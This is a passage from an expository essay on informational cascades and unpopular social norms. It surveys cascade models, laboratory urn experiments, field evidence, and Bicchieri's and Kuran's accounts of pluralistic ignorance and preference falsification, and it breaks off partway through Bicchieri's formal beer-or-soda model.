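But that requires people to know how tastes are distributed. Frick, Iijima and Ishii modeled a large population whose members repeatedly meet at random and see each other's actions. If the members are even slightly wrong about the distribution of tastes, they eventually become almost certain of the same answer, whatever the truth is. For norms, this is the most worrying result here, because people are often wrong about what others like.

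The 1992 paper also mentions that people who don't know their predecessors' tastes may join an adoption cascade that is good for the people who started it but bad for themselves.

### Which kinds of conformity grow firmer

Conformity held up by sanctions or a taste for conforming grows firmer as more people conform, while a pure cascade doesn't. We can calculate this difference with a variation on the binary model from the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues. Suppose that being right about the seed is worth 1, and that each farmer who has already planted adds 0.001 to the payoff from planting and takes 0.001 off the payoff from refusing. These adjustments could represent neighbors' disapproval or a dislike of standing out.

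Bob now follows Ann whatever his trial shows, because the tiny bonus breaks his tie. Everyone else follows her too, so all their choices are based only on Ann's trial. The next table shows how accurate an unfavorable public report must be before a farmer whose own trial went badly will refuse.

| Farmers who have already planted | Pure cascade | With a small reward for conforming |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 51% |
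| 100 | 57% | 60% |
| 300 | 57% | 80% |
| More than 500 | 57% | No report is enough |

At first the reward makes the group's choice easier to change, because less evidence supports it. With 300 farmers, changing it takes a fairly good report, and with more than 500, a farmer would plant even if she knew the seed was worthless.

Growing firmness doesn't prove that people are under pressure, however. If their signals are strong enough for them to learn the truth, they should become harder to sway as evidence accumulates. They can also grow too firm because they mistake copied choices for independent evidence. Bohren (2016), in *Informational herding with model misspecification*, showed that such errors can let bad choices persist even when there is enough information to correct them.

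Most real conformity probably has more than one cause, as Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge. A cascade may determine which practice a group adopts, and sanctions may then keep it in place. But a pure cascade among people who reason correctly shouldn't survive much credible evidence against it. If the manager and his colleagues kept paying bribes after they all learned that most of them disliked doing so, something else would have to be sustaining the practice, such as the fear of losing contracts to competitors who still pay.

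## Tests of the cascade model in the laboratory and the field

Real cascades will be as fragile as the model predicts only if people reason like Carol. She has to work out what Ann and Bob probably knew, weigh that against her own bad trial, and plant the seed at odds only slightly better than even. Economists have tested this by putting volunteers in a line and giving them the signals. The experimenters therefore know everyone's evidence and the right answer, which nobody watching real farmers would know.

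### Six people and two urns

In 1997, Anderson and Holt ran the experiment that became the standard design. They used two urns containing balls of two colors, with a different color making up two thirds of the balls in each urn. They picked an urn at random without revealing which. Six people then took turns guessing which urn it was, and correct guesses earned money. Before guessing, each person privately saw one ball from the urn and learned all the earlier guesses. This is the binary model with an accuracy of 2/3, and in theory one urn should lead by two guesses at some point in the six turns more than 90 percent of the time.

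*Self-correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2004; final version 2007) tabulates 45 of Anderson and Holt's rounds. In 64 percent of them, a cascade started and lasted through the sixth person. In another 27 percent, a cascade started but someone broke it.

Some of these runs would have happened without copying, since most people see a ball of the urn's majority color. But fewer than 30 percent of the rounds would have had such an unbroken run if everyone had gone by her own ball, so people were following each other.

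But participants didn't follow cascades as reliably as Carol. Those whose ball contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time. Nearly 5 percent of those whose ball agreed with it also went against it, which is hard to explain except as a mistake.

In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) ran an experiment to test whether people in cascades use Bayes' rule, and found little evidence that they do. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better. But that rule can't explain why Anderson and Holt saw so many unbroken runs, so people probably start from their own signal and give it up when enough others disagree.

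### Longer lines

Six people are too few to show whether a cascade lasts, so Goeree and colleagues tested groups of 20 and 40 at Caltech and UCLA. Each participant saw an urn of nine gray balls on a screen and picked one to reveal its color. The urn's majority color accounted for five of the balls in some sessions and six in others. Participants then guessed the majority color in a random order, and each guess appeared on everyone's screen. A correct guess earned $1.00 and a wrong one 10 cents.

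In the model, each line should have one cascade, which starts early and never ends. A cascade started in all 322 lines, but the first cascade lasted to the end in only 25 of them.

| Accuracy of one draw | People in line | Lines | Lines with an unbroken cascade | Cascades per line | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 6/9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
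| 6/9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

These numbers overstate how changeable the crowds were. Goeree and colleagues counted a single guess against the crowd as the end of a cascade, and counted a new cascade if the next person sided with the crowd again. Most broken cascades re-formed on the same side. But after a break, wrong cascades switched to the right answer more than 21 percent of the time, while correct ones switched to the wrong answer less than 6 percent of the time. The last cascade in a line was therefore more likely to be correct than the first.

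The binary model doesn't allow for this gradual correction, because choices within a cascade contain no information. In the experiment, however, 84 percent of the people who broke a cascade had seen a ball that contradicted it, so a break was evidence against the crowd's choice. The independent farmers in Peres and colleagues' hypothetical example would help their neighbors in the same way.

Goeree and colleagues explain the breaks by assuming that people make mistakes, but make fewer when mistakes cost more. Suppose a person thinks the crowd is right with probability π. In their model, she follows it with probability

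1 / (1 + exp(λ(1 − 2π)))

where λ measures how strongly she responds to the difference in expected payoff. If λ is zero, she guesses at random. If it is very large, she practically always makes the better choice.

We can apply this to Carol, assuming each draw is right two times in three. In the experiment, people with evenly balanced evidence followed their own ball 85 percent of the time. If Bob does the same, Carol should be 62 percent confident that the crowd is right after a contrary ball and 87 percent confident after a matching one. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck quote an estimate of 4.4 for λ from the published version of the study in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*. With that value, Carol goes against the crowd 25 percent of the time after a contrary ball and 4 percent of the time after a matching one, much like Anderson and Holt's participants.

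If everyone after Carol departs from the cascade at the same rates, a correct cascade lasts through 18 more choices about 12 percent of the time, and a wrong one about 3 percent. In the experiment, 12 of the 90 lines of this kind, or 13 percent, had an unbroken cascade.

But the rates shouldn't stay quite constant. When anyone might break a cascade, each person who doesn't adds a little evidence in its favor. So in this model, unlike the original one, a long cascade is harder to break than a short one.

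The accuracy of the draws also mattered much more than it should have in the original model. Unbroken cascades were nearly five times as common with the more accurate draws. In one additional session, where draws were right 3/4 of the time, 28 of 30 lines of 20 people had an unbroken cascade. This may be because mistakes cost more when draws are more accurate. At these stakes, going against the crowd after a contrary ball costs Carol about 7 cents on average if draws are right 5/9 of the time, 22 cents if 2/3, and 33 cents if 3/4. The additional session isn't much evidence on its own, but it suggests that cascades can last quite well when signals are fairly accurate.

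### How much evidence people need before they follow

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this type. For each situation, he used the data to estimate how often a person's own signal was wrong, given what others had chosen. A person who wants to be right should go against her signal whenever the odds that it is wrong are better than 1 to 1. The average participant did so only when the odds were better than 2 to 1. In the seed example, Carol's odds are 17 to 13, so by this standard she would have refused to plant.

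Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a problem with Weizsäcker's calculation. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the same data, although participants knew the true accuracy. In small samples, a few unlucky draws can make accurate signals look inaccurate. For four of the experimental treatments, the method implied that the first person in line should go against her own signal, although she had no other information.

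Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the analysis with the true accuracies, using nearly the same data, which covered 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. The bias remained but was smaller. People seemed to follow others only when the probability that their own signal was wrong reached about 61 percent, compared with 68 percent by Weizsäcker's method. They followed others 60 percent of the time when that was the better choice, compared with 44 percent in Weizsäcker's analysis, and followed their own signal 92 percent of the time when that was better.

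These errors didn't cost participants much. When they should have followed others, participants earned 87 percent of what the best choices would have earned. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer found hardly any bias toward people's own signals. Those participants faced many more situations than usual, so practice may reduce the bias.

One way to describe the bias is to raise the likelihood ratio of a person's own signal to a power, α. An α of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a higher α means she gives her own signal too much weight. According to Cavatorta and colleagues, Goeree and colleagues estimated α at more than 2 in their own data and at 1.5 in Anderson and Holt's. If α is 2, a ball that should double the odds quadruples them. In the urn example above, Carol's odds in favor of the crowd are 3.3 to 1 before she looks at her own ball, so with an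 α of 2, a contrary ball would turn her against it.

As Cavatorta and colleagues point out, the usual urn experiment can detect participants following others too little, but not too much. Once one side is two guesses ahead, participants should follow it whichever ball they draw. When it is only one guess ahead, a participant whose ball favors the other side has no reason to prefer either guess, so following is not an error.

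### Asking people what they would have done

The usual design has a second difficulty. If a participant's signal agrees with the crowd, researchers can't tell from her choice which of them she followed, so they can't establish that she was in a cascade.

Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, elicited participants' beliefs as well as observing their choices. They also used signals that varied continuously instead of two colors of ball. With such signals, a herd can form without a cascade, as in Smith and Sørensen's theory, and participants' beliefs can be used to tell the two apart. Cavatorta and colleagues list this experiment among those in which people gave their own information too much weight.

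Cavatorta and colleagues tested for cascade behavior more directly. They asked 195 people, mostly undergraduates at University College London, what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one in every situation they might face. The computer assigned the signals and the places in line only after they had answered. Anyone who gave the same answer for both signals was showing cascade behavior, and the experimenters didn't have to guess what that person would have done after the other signal.

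Participants decided whether to invest in a project after receiving signals that were right 70 percent of the time. They knew how many people before them had invested, but not how many had declined or their own place in line. An entrepreneur considering a new technology is often in this position, since she can see which firms have adopted it but not which ones considered and rejected it.

If you have a good signal and see that nobody has invested, you may be first, or a dozen people ahead of you may all have declined. If everyone in your position were discouraged and declined, there would never be any investments. You would then learn nothing about the project from seeing none, and would do better to follow your own signal. Cavatorta and colleagues prove that following it is the best choice here whatever the other participants do.

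Many participants declined to invest even with a good signal. When no one had invested yet, participants with a good signal invested 71 percent of the time in groups of three, 46 percent in groups of ten, and 41 percent in groups of 19. In the larger groups, slightly more than half of the answers for this situation were to decline regardless of the signal, a cascade that should never occur under the theory.

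Holding back despite a good signal would have been a small mistake if everyone else had behaved as the theory predicts, because the odds in favor of the project would have been only 1.001 to 1 in groups of 19. But many people with good signals were holding back, so the lack of investments was weaker evidence against the project. The actual odds were about 1.4 to 1 in groups of 19 and 1.6 to 1 in groups of ten.

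When many others had invested, participants followed them too rarely. A person with a bad signal should invest once she sees two investments in a group of three, four in a group of ten, or seven in a group of 19. Participants who had seen at least that many chose to invest regardless of their signal 82 percent of the time in groups of three, but only 64 percent in groups of ten and 51 percent in groups of 19.

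Overall, participants chose correctly between 61 and 66 percent of the time, depending on the size of the group. They could have been right 70 percent of the time by following only their own signals.

### When people follow too much

In the original model, a latecomer with better information breaks the cascade. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, tested whether such people trust their own information. Seven participants guessed in public, one after another, with signals that were right two times in three. Eight others saw these guesses and made their own in private, with signals that were right 57, 67 or 86 percent of the time.

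A run of matching public guesses, however long, contained the information of at most two signals, which gives odds of about 4 to 1. The best-informed observers had signals that were right 86 percent of the time, a likelihood ratio of 6 to 1. They should therefore never have followed the crowd against their own signal, even though one of the two answers was slightly more likely at the start.

But once the guesses against their signal outnumbered those for it by at least four, they typically followed the majority. They would have earned more without seeing the other guesses. Observers with the weakest signals made the opposite error. After a single contrary guess, they followed it only slightly more often than their own signal, although the incentive to follow it was 1.75 times as strong as the incentive not to.

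If well-informed people give in to a large enough crowd, a wrong cascade can become harder to break as it grows, even without sanctions or a preference for conformity. That would conflict with the prediction that cascades stay fragile.

March and Ziegelmeyer ran three more experiments to find out why people made these errors. In one, observers saw the others' signals directly. In another, they saw guesses made by computers that they knew followed the rational strategy. In the third, they saw guesses made by people.

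Observers with strong signals gave in too easily even when they could see the others' signals, so part of their error was combining evidence badly. They gave in even more easily to the computers' guesses, so they were also reading too much into each guess. One way to do this is naive inference, treating each observed choice as independent evidence although many of those observed were copying. March and Ziegelmeyer cite another experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker that found strong evidence of naive inference.

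Observers with weak or medium signals, however, learned fairly well from a few guesses by computers but less well from guesses by people. They wrongly thought that other people's guesses hardly reflected those people's own signals, so they saw little to learn from the guesses. Apparent stubbornness may therefore be distrust of other people's reasoning.

People tend to lean too heavily on their own signals in urn experiments where everyone has equally modest evidence and sees every earlier choice, which makes cascades rarer and less lasting than the model predicts. This is the usual conclusion, but it doesn't apply to all learning from others. Cavatorta's participants read too much into an absence of investors, and March and Ziegelmeyer's best-informed observers gave in to crowds that knew less than they did.

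### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually can't see people's private signals, and choices alone reveal little. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol plant the new seed and Dan refuses. Dan may be acting rationally, even though he seems to have broken a cascade, which no rational farmer would do. If Bob and Carol follow Ann whenever they are indifferent, they would have planted regardless of what their own trials showed. Ann's choice is then the only evidence Dan has from the others. If his own trial went badly, he is indifferent and may reasonably refuse. Goeree and colleagues point out that if indifferent people can choose either option, any sequence of choices fits the theory for some set of signals.

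In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List (2006) observed professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade in a controlled experiment. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, the traders followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals. The experiment shows that the copying the cascade model describes isn't confined to students, but not how often cascades occur in actual trading, where prices also respond to what traders do.

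Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Zhang of a real decision with much higher stakes, in which patients turned down good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. The setting closely resembles the model, since the patients decide one after another and an earlier refusal may be a sign that something is wrong with the kidney. But if ten patients refuse the same kidney, their doctors may all have noticed a defect that doesn't appear in the researcher's data. And even if earlier refusals put later patients off, those patients may still be giving some weight to their own doctors' opinions. To establish a cascade, a researcher would have to show that these patients would have refused even if their doctors' opinions had been favorable.

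The survey also describes field experiments on hiring, in which employers treated gaps in a résumé as a sign that other employers had rejected the applicant. This is good evidence that employers learn from what they think others have decided. Their behavior would be a cascade only if no private information about the applicant could have changed their decision.

Other cases may not involve learning about quality. In the 2004 Democratic primaries, early victories helped John Kerry win later ones. Voters may have inferred that Kerry was the better candidate, but they may also have wanted to back someone who could win the nomination. When Milgram and colleagues had confederates stand in the street and stare up at nothing, passersby stopped and did the same. They were imitating the confederates, but looking up takes very little effort, and they probably had no private information to ignore.

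Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) found unusually clear evidence of imitation in an artificial online music market. More than 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs, while others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each one. The second group was divided among eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts. Popular songs became more dominant when people could see the counts, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Because people were assigned to worlds at random, differences in the songs or the audiences can't explain these results.

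But visitors could listen to a song before downloading it, so the counts may have affected their choice of songs to try more than their opinions of those songs. Listeners also had different tastes, so there was no single right answer. A newcomer could learn from a high count about the other listeners' tastes as well as about the song.

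## Bicchieri's criticism: followers misread what others want

Other people's tastes may be all that matters when someone is deciding whether to follow a norm, unlike when someone is choosing a song to download. A prison guard who sees his colleagues treat inmates harshly knows how he feels about it, but not whether they feel the same way.

Bicchieri and Fukui (1999) discussed such cases in *The great illusion*, arguing that harmful norms often last, and not because people think they are good. They were responding to social scientists who think that a norm can't last unless it is useful, because people sooner or later notice that a norm is harmful and then quickly stop following it. The original cascade model can't explain why someone follows a norm she hates. Farmers in a wrong cascade plant bad seed because they think it is probably good, and she hasn't made that mistake.

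Bicchieri reused part of the article in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), including the reply to those social scientists almost word for word, but changed the emphasis. The article, published in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, turns early on to business and uses the bribery of public officials as its example. In the book, bribery is one item in a list that also includes gang violence and binge eating, and Bicchieri says she won't apply her model to any particular situation. She starts instead with how norms form. People in a new situation believe that some rule exists and try to work out what it is. There is no rule, but they create one by acting on their best guess.

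### What Bicchieri changes

In Bicchieri's version, people are in the manager's position and don't know what the others prefer. In one of her examples, some people prefer beer and others prefer soda, and nobody knows which group is larger. The arithmetic hardly changes, since "most people like beer" replaces "the seed is good".

However, diners and students follow others for different reasons. A diner who follows a crowd into a restaurant wants a good dinner, and would enjoy it just as much alone. A student who finds out that most people like beer hasn't learned that she would like it. She has a reason to order it only if she wants to fit in or fears what will happen if she doesn't. Bicchieri therefore must add a preference for conforming, which Bikhchandani and colleagues had listed among the older explanations but left out of their model.

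She also changes the timing. The farmers choose one at a time, but a new class of students arrives on campus all at once. In Bicchieri's model, a few people act first, all at the same moment, and everyone else then acts together after seeing them. This makes the theory fit more groups, though the choices still happen in order, in two steps. Bikhchandani and colleagues wrote in 1992 that their theory doesn't need people to choose strictly one at a time, as long as enough of them choose after seeing others. They expected similar results when people see only the last few choices, or a total such as sales figures. Unpopular norms don't depend on simultaneous choice, however. *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations*, by Neill, showed that most people can end up choosing what they dislike even when they choose one after another.

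The assumption about sincerity matters more. Carol allows for the fact that Bob may have copied Ann, but the followers in Bicchieri's account make no such allowance. Each assumes that most of the others really prefer what they choose, although he knows that this isn't true of himself, so he counts everyone who joins as one more supporter. A rational farmer learns no more from a thousand planted fields than from the first two, but a student on a campus full of heavy drinkers may conclude that support for heavy drinking is overwhelming.

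Bicchieri also distinguishes descriptive norms from social norms. People follow a descriptive norm, such as a fashion, because they expect enough others to follow it. They follow a social norm if they expect enough others to follow it and also think enough others expect them to. Some people comply with a social norm because they accept others' expectations as legitimate, while others comply only if they think someone will punish them for refusing.

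The same behavior can be a descriptive norm for one person and a social norm for another. One student drinks because that is what students seem to do, and she may order a soda when she has little to lose by it. Another thinks the group will shun her if she doesn't drink, so she is much more careful about ordering one.

The manager who pays bribes therefore has several beliefs about his colleagues, and some can be right while others are wrong. He is right that they pay bribes but wrong that they approve of it. He may also be right that they expect him to pay, in which case learning how they feel about bribery would solve only part of his problem.

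### How badly people misjudge each other

Psychologists call this mistake pluralistic ignorance. It occurs when people who behave alike each wrongly believe that the others' private attitudes differ from their own. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, quotes a 1938 description in which "no one believes, but everyone believes that everyone else believes", though real cases are usually less extreme.

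One of the earliest examples of pluralistic ignorance comes from Daniel Katz, a student of the psychologist Floyd Allport, who coined the term. Around 1930, Katz surveyed college students about admitting racial minorities to fraternities. Most white fraternity members consistently voted against it, although they said they had no personal objection. They wrongly thought that most other members objected.

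Bicchieri cites Kauffman's study of prison guards, in which 78 percent approved of an officer defending an accused inmate at a disciplinary hearing. Only 44 percent of those who approved thought that other guards would agree, so about a third of all the guards both approved and expected their colleagues to.

She also cites O'Gorman's work on white Americans' attitudes to racial segregation. Only 18 percent of those polled favored it, but 47 percent believed that most white people did. Even if every supporter of segregation held that belief, at least 29 percent of the sample held it without favoring segregation themselves, which is more than a third of those who didn't favor it. But slightly more than half of the sample did not think that segregation had majority support.

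Schanck's 1932 study of Baptists and Methodists in a community he called Elm Hollow shows how the mistake can survive among people who know each other. Church members supported the church's rules more strongly in public than in private. They knew this about themselves but believed the gap was much smaller among other members.

Prentice and Miller studied drinking among Princeton students, who saw heavy drinking as part of belonging on campus. Newcomers looked at how much other students drank, took that as the norm, and tried to adapt to it. Bicchieri thinks a first-year student may eventually come to like the norm, especially if she had no firm view to begin with.

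If many students come to accept the norm themselves, their mistaken belief that others support it becomes true. Surveys would then miss much of the past pluralistic ignorance, as the 2023 review points out. But some people continue to support the norm only in public and feel alienated from the group.

People don't always think others are more conservative or harsher than themselves. Korte found in 1972 that students at Vassar College, which had a liberal reputation, thought their peers were more liberal than they were themselves. In all these cases, people overestimate support for whatever the group officially stands for.

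This can happen alongside the false consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others are like them, though the two may seem to conflict. Sympathetic guards may give higher estimates of their colleagues' sympathy than harsh guards do, while both groups still underestimate how sympathetic the average guard is.

Survey respondents may also want to impress the interviewer. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, argue that a "private" preference is usually one that people reveal to some people and hide from others. Some of O'Gorman's respondents may have wanted to seem tolerant. But for most white people to have favored segregation, true support would have had to be nearly three times what respondents admitted, and a wish to seem tolerant seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

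It is harder to establish that these mistakes kept the norms going. Bicchieri says only that a racist norm might have survived if people had acted on their false belief about the majority. Laws and violence also supported segregation.

Her evidence about the Ik of Uganda is weaker. According to the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, the Ik tried hard to avoid accepting help, because their norms of reciprocity would have obliged them to return it. Bicchieri takes this as a sign that most of them disliked the norms, but someone can avoid a burdensome obligation and still think it is fair.

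### Why people believe the performance

Pluralistic ignorance can arise without anyone pretending. In a large group, people see only some of the other members, and the most visible ones may not be typical. Klofas and Toch found that the prison guards and prisoners with the hardest views tended to think of themselves as spokesmen for everyone else. In Elm Hollow, Schanck traced part of the problem to one especially devout and outspoken church member. These people meant what they said, but others mistakenly treated them as representative, which is a different mistake from the one in Bicchieri's model.

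But one mistake can follow the other. Bicchieri quotes Tocqueville on the decline of the French church in the eighteenth century. Believers who thought they were alone feared isolation more than error, so they pretended to share the hostility of a vocal minority. A believer who looked at people like himself then saw more apparent unbelievers. Meeting more people could have corrected his impression if the only problem had been a loud minority, but it could make the impression worse once the quiet majority was pretending too.

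Oddly, people who are pretending don't suspect others of pretending too. One explanation is that nobody can see another person's fear of embarrassment. In a 1987 experiment by Miller and McFarland, participants didn't understand an assignment but avoided asking the experimenter about it. They said fear of embarrassment had stopped them, but they thought the others had kept quiet because they understood it.

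People also overestimate how much their own feelings show. In experiments by Gilovich and colleagues, people who tried to hide their disgust at a foul-tasting drink hid it better than they thought. A witness to an accident may make the same mistake. She looks as calm as everyone else but thinks her alarm is visible, so she concludes that the others are less worried than she is.

Culture may add to this by teaching people to explain what others do by what they want, and to overlook social pressure. Bicchieri cites Wuthnow's research on American volunteers, many of whom explained even their own kindness as self-interest. One member of a rescue squad mentioned being able to park anywhere, which is a weak reason to take on dangerous work. This suggests that people's accounts of their own motives aren't very reliable either, so what they say in surveys and experiments about why they conform may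 also be partly wrong.

Bicchieri also argues that a person who conforms because he fears punishment must believe that someone is willing to punish him. If he thought that everyone else conformed only out of the same fear, he would have nobody to fear. She concludes that this fear depends on believing that others are committed to the norm for different reasons.

This seems too strong, because fear of punishment requires a belief that some people will punish, but not that most people are sincere. A guard can be afraid of three hardliners while suspecting that all his other colleagues are pretending. He may also expect the pretenders to turn on him to protect themselves.

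Talking helps clear up the misunderstanding only if people are candid. In Elm Hollow, people talked about religion, but they said what they thought a good church member should say. They couldn't speak frankly about forbidden pleasures such as card games, because everyone else seemed to obey the rules and raising the subject might have led to ostracism. Their silence made everyone seem even more obedient.

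### Whether following is rational

Bicchieri defends other people who follow norms they dislike in the same way that she defends the businessman who pays bribes. A gang member, for example, wants the other members to accept him and thinks that they admire violence. If he is right, violence may well be the best way to win their approval. But it is fair to ask whether he should believe that they admire violence.

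As before, the manager disapproves of bribes and knows that either 70 percent of his colleagues approve of them or 70 percent disapprove. Suppose now that each colleague either acts on his own view or pays regardless of it, and that the manager has an estimate of how many do each. The table shows how confident he should be that most of them approve.

| Colleagues he thinks act on their own view | After seeing 3 pay | After seeing 10 pay |
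|---|---|---|
| All | 84% | more than 99% |
| Half | 49% | 86% |
| One in ten | 33% | 40% |

Even if he thinks only half of them are sincere, ten payments are good evidence, because a sincere opponent would probably have refused by then. Bayes' rule applies in every row, but it doesn't determine which row he should be in.

He has some evidence about that, since he would pay despite disapproving. If he is at all typical, he belongs near the bottom of the table. To stay in the top row, he has to think he is unusual. Bicchieri concedes much of this. She compares people in this position to bad scientists who ignore important evidence, their own motives, for no apparent good reason.

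Philosophers disagree about whether this misreading is always irrational. Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen (2014), in *On the rationality of pluralistic ignorance*, argue that pluralistic ignorance can arise in groups of perfectly rational people. Others object that each person has to recognize his own dishonesty while believing that everyone around him is perfectly honest, which looks irrational. *A Logical Model of Pluralistic Ignorance* (2022) answers that this objection depends on assumptions about how well people know their own minds. For example, a guard who doesn't realize that his toughness is an act can't use it as evidence that his colleagues are acting.

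Bjerring and colleagues are surely right that people can misread what a group wants without reasoning badly. The first few people a newcomer meets may sincerely like a norm that most of the group dislikes, and she would then be mistaken through bad luck. A loud minority can mislead a careful observer in much the same way.

It is harder to defend a guard who has worked with the same people for 20 years, knows he has been pretending, and has never wondered whether they are too. Most of Bicchieri's examples are closer to this guard than to the newcomer. Her claim that following is rational is best read as meaning that the choice is rational given what the follower believes. In the original cascade model, the follower's beliefs are rational too.

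### Hiding a preference on purpose

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly supporting something one privately dislikes. As Ross and Wang describe his account, a person can benefit from a public preference in three ways. She gets intrinsic utility if she benefits from what society ends up doing, whatever she said about it. She gets reputational utility from how others respond to what she says, and expressive utility from being sincere. Since one person's opinion hardly affects what society does, she decides what to say by weighing her reputation against her wish to be honest.

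Kuran's main examples are revolutions, such as the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Ross and Wang suggest that his account also fits smaller changes, such as when businesspeople turned against lunchtime drinking near the end of the twentieth century.

Preference falsification is an act and pluralistic ignorance is a mistaken belief about other people, and either can occur without the other. For example, a dictator's subjects may falsify their preferences by praising him in public while knowing that their neighbors hate him too.

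Ross and Wang use college drinking as an example of the opposite case, in which people misread others without hiding a preference of their own. Students overestimate how much others drink, and some drink more as a result, but many may never have formed an opinion about whether students should drink. If Kauffman's guards acted tougher than they felt, they were both misreading each other and hiding their own preferences.

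Ross and Wang complain that researchers conflate these ideas, and that Bicchieri does so in her 2017 book on changing norms. She assumes that people in a state of pluralistic ignorance privately reject the norm, which means that they must be falsifying their preferences, but she neither uses the term nor cites Kuran. Her 2006 book does cite him, for his account of why communism lasted. But the complaint applies to that book too, because it treats baffled students in a lecture and violent gang members as examples of the same thing, even though the students are hiding confusion, which nobody in the room supports.

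According to Ross and Wang, a norm can collapse suddenly when people who have been hiding what they want discover how many others have been hiding the same thing. But if people have only misjudged what is normal, Ross and Wang expect change to be slow, as with binge drinking at American colleges, which had declined only gradually by 2018.

Speed alone is a poor test, though. The original cascade model also predicts sudden reversals, without assuming that anyone hides their opinion. A custom that disappears in a year may have had secret opponents, or it may have had sincere followers who never had much evidence for it. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what people thought before the change.

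### What Bikhchandani and colleagues could reply

Bikhchandani and colleagues never claimed that everyone has the same tastes in real life. They already mention, in the conclusion of their 1992 paper, people who join a cascade that is bad for them because they don't know their predecessors' tastes. They also guessed in a footnote that not knowing other people's preferences could shift cascades and cause fads.

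This anticipates part of Bicchieri's criticism, but it still concerns a person who wants only what is best for herself. A farmer with dry soil might copy neighbors with wet soil, not realizing that their seed won't grow on her land, but she would stop once she found out. Bicchieri's student, by contrast, knew from the start that she didn't like beer, and she keeps drinking it.

They could also reply that they never meant their model to explain conformity alone. They looked for examples without sanctions to isolate the effect of learning from others, but acknowledged that real cases usually combine it with other causes of conformity. They discussed Kuran's work on revolutions, in which people become more willing to oppose a government in public once they believe it will fall. They thought a cascade could explain how a society moves from little public opposition to widespread opposition, as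 each person sees what earlier people have done. They could fairly call Bicchieri's theory one of the combinations they had recommended.

Bicchieri adds to their account the mistaken belief that others follow the norm sincerely. Cascades and sanctions can combine even if everyone reasons correctly. If the manager and his colleagues all knew that they all hated paying bribes and paid only for fear of losing contracts, they would learn nothing from a survey of their opinions. The survey could change what they do only if, as Bicchieri assumes, they have been wrong about each other.

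## Bicchieri's model of how an unpopular norm forms and collapses

*Informational Cascades and Unpopular Norms* (Bicchieri, 2012) uses a small formal model to show how a group can end up wrong about itself even if none of its members starts out with a false belief. It is chapter 5 of *The Grammar of Society*, which the publisher put online in 2012.

Suppose each student in the same new class has to order either beer or soda. The students know that 90 percent of the class prefers one drink and 10 percent prefers the other, but not which drink the majority prefers. In fact, 90 percent prefer soda. Bicchieri writes *p* for the majority's share of the group.

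The model assumes that students know the size of the majority but not whether it prefers beer or soda. It doesn't depend on their knowing the size, though. One student could think the majority is 51 percent and another that it is 99 percent, and they would still behave in the same way, as long as everyone starts out thinking the majority is equally likely to prefer beer or soda.

### What conformists and trendsetters want

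Each student tries to keep two kinds of loss small. Her utility is

*U* = −(*x* − *m*)² − (β/2)(*x* − *y*)² − *d*

Here *x* is her order (0 for soda, 1 for beer), *m* is what she thinks the majority prefers, and *y* is what she herself prefers. If she can't tell what the majority prefers, *m* is 1/2. The first term is her loss from differing from the majority, and the second is her loss from drinking something she doesn't like. The number β measures how much her own taste matters to her. The last term, *d*, is a small loss that some students incur by waiting.

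Most students are conformists, with a β of 0, and care only about drinking what the majority likes. A few are trendsetters, with a β of 1, who also want to express their own taste. A trendsetter who likes soda and knows that the majority likes beer still orders beer, because she would lose 1 by ordering soda and only 1/2 by ordering beer. In Kuran's account of revolutions, as Ross and Wang describe it, the people who weaken an established norm value sincerity too much to go along with it. In Bicchieri's formula, a person would need a β above 2 to refuse to conform in this way.

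A conformist in this model follows a majority of any size. Bicchieri thinks this makes sense for elections and corruption, where everyone wants to be on the winning side even if it wins with 51 percent. It makes less sense for drinking, since few people are afraid of belonging to a minority of 49 percent.

### Why trendsetters go first

Students can order at time 1 or time 2. At time 1 nobody has ordered, so *m* is 1/2 and a student who orders then loses 1/4 from the first term, whichever drink she picks. A conformist who waits may find out what the majority wants, and then she loses nothing. If she doesn't find out, she loses 1/4, the same as if she had ordered at time 1. Waiting can't increase her loss, so she waits.

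A trendsetter who orders at time 1 gets the drink she likes and loses 1/4. If she waits and learns what the majority wants, she will go along with it. Bicchieri assumes she thinks the majority is equally likely to share her taste or not, so she has a one-half chance of getting a drink she dislikes and losing 1/2, an average loss of 1/4. If she waits and learns nothing, she also loses 1/4. Waiting itself adds a small loss, so she orders at time 1.

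This balance is fairly delicate. A trendsetter's own taste is evidence about the majority, and Bicchieri counts this evidence at time 2 but not at time 1. Suppose a trendsetter did count it, and could watch two others before ordering. With a 90 percent majority, both would order against her taste 9 percent of the time, and she would then do better to follow them. If her loss depends on what the majority really wants, being able to follow them is worth 0.027 to her. She will still go first if her impatience outweighs that gain, which is a low threshold for someone who likes to speak up.

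### Taste as a signal

At time 2, the conformists look at the trendsetters' orders. Trendsetters are a random sample of the class and have ordered what they like, so each order for beer has a likelihood ratio of *p* to 1 − *p*, or 9 to 1, in favor of a beer-loving majority. A conformist's own taste is evidence of the same strength, like the manager's distaste for bribery. So

odds that the majority prefers beer = (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(*b* − *s*)

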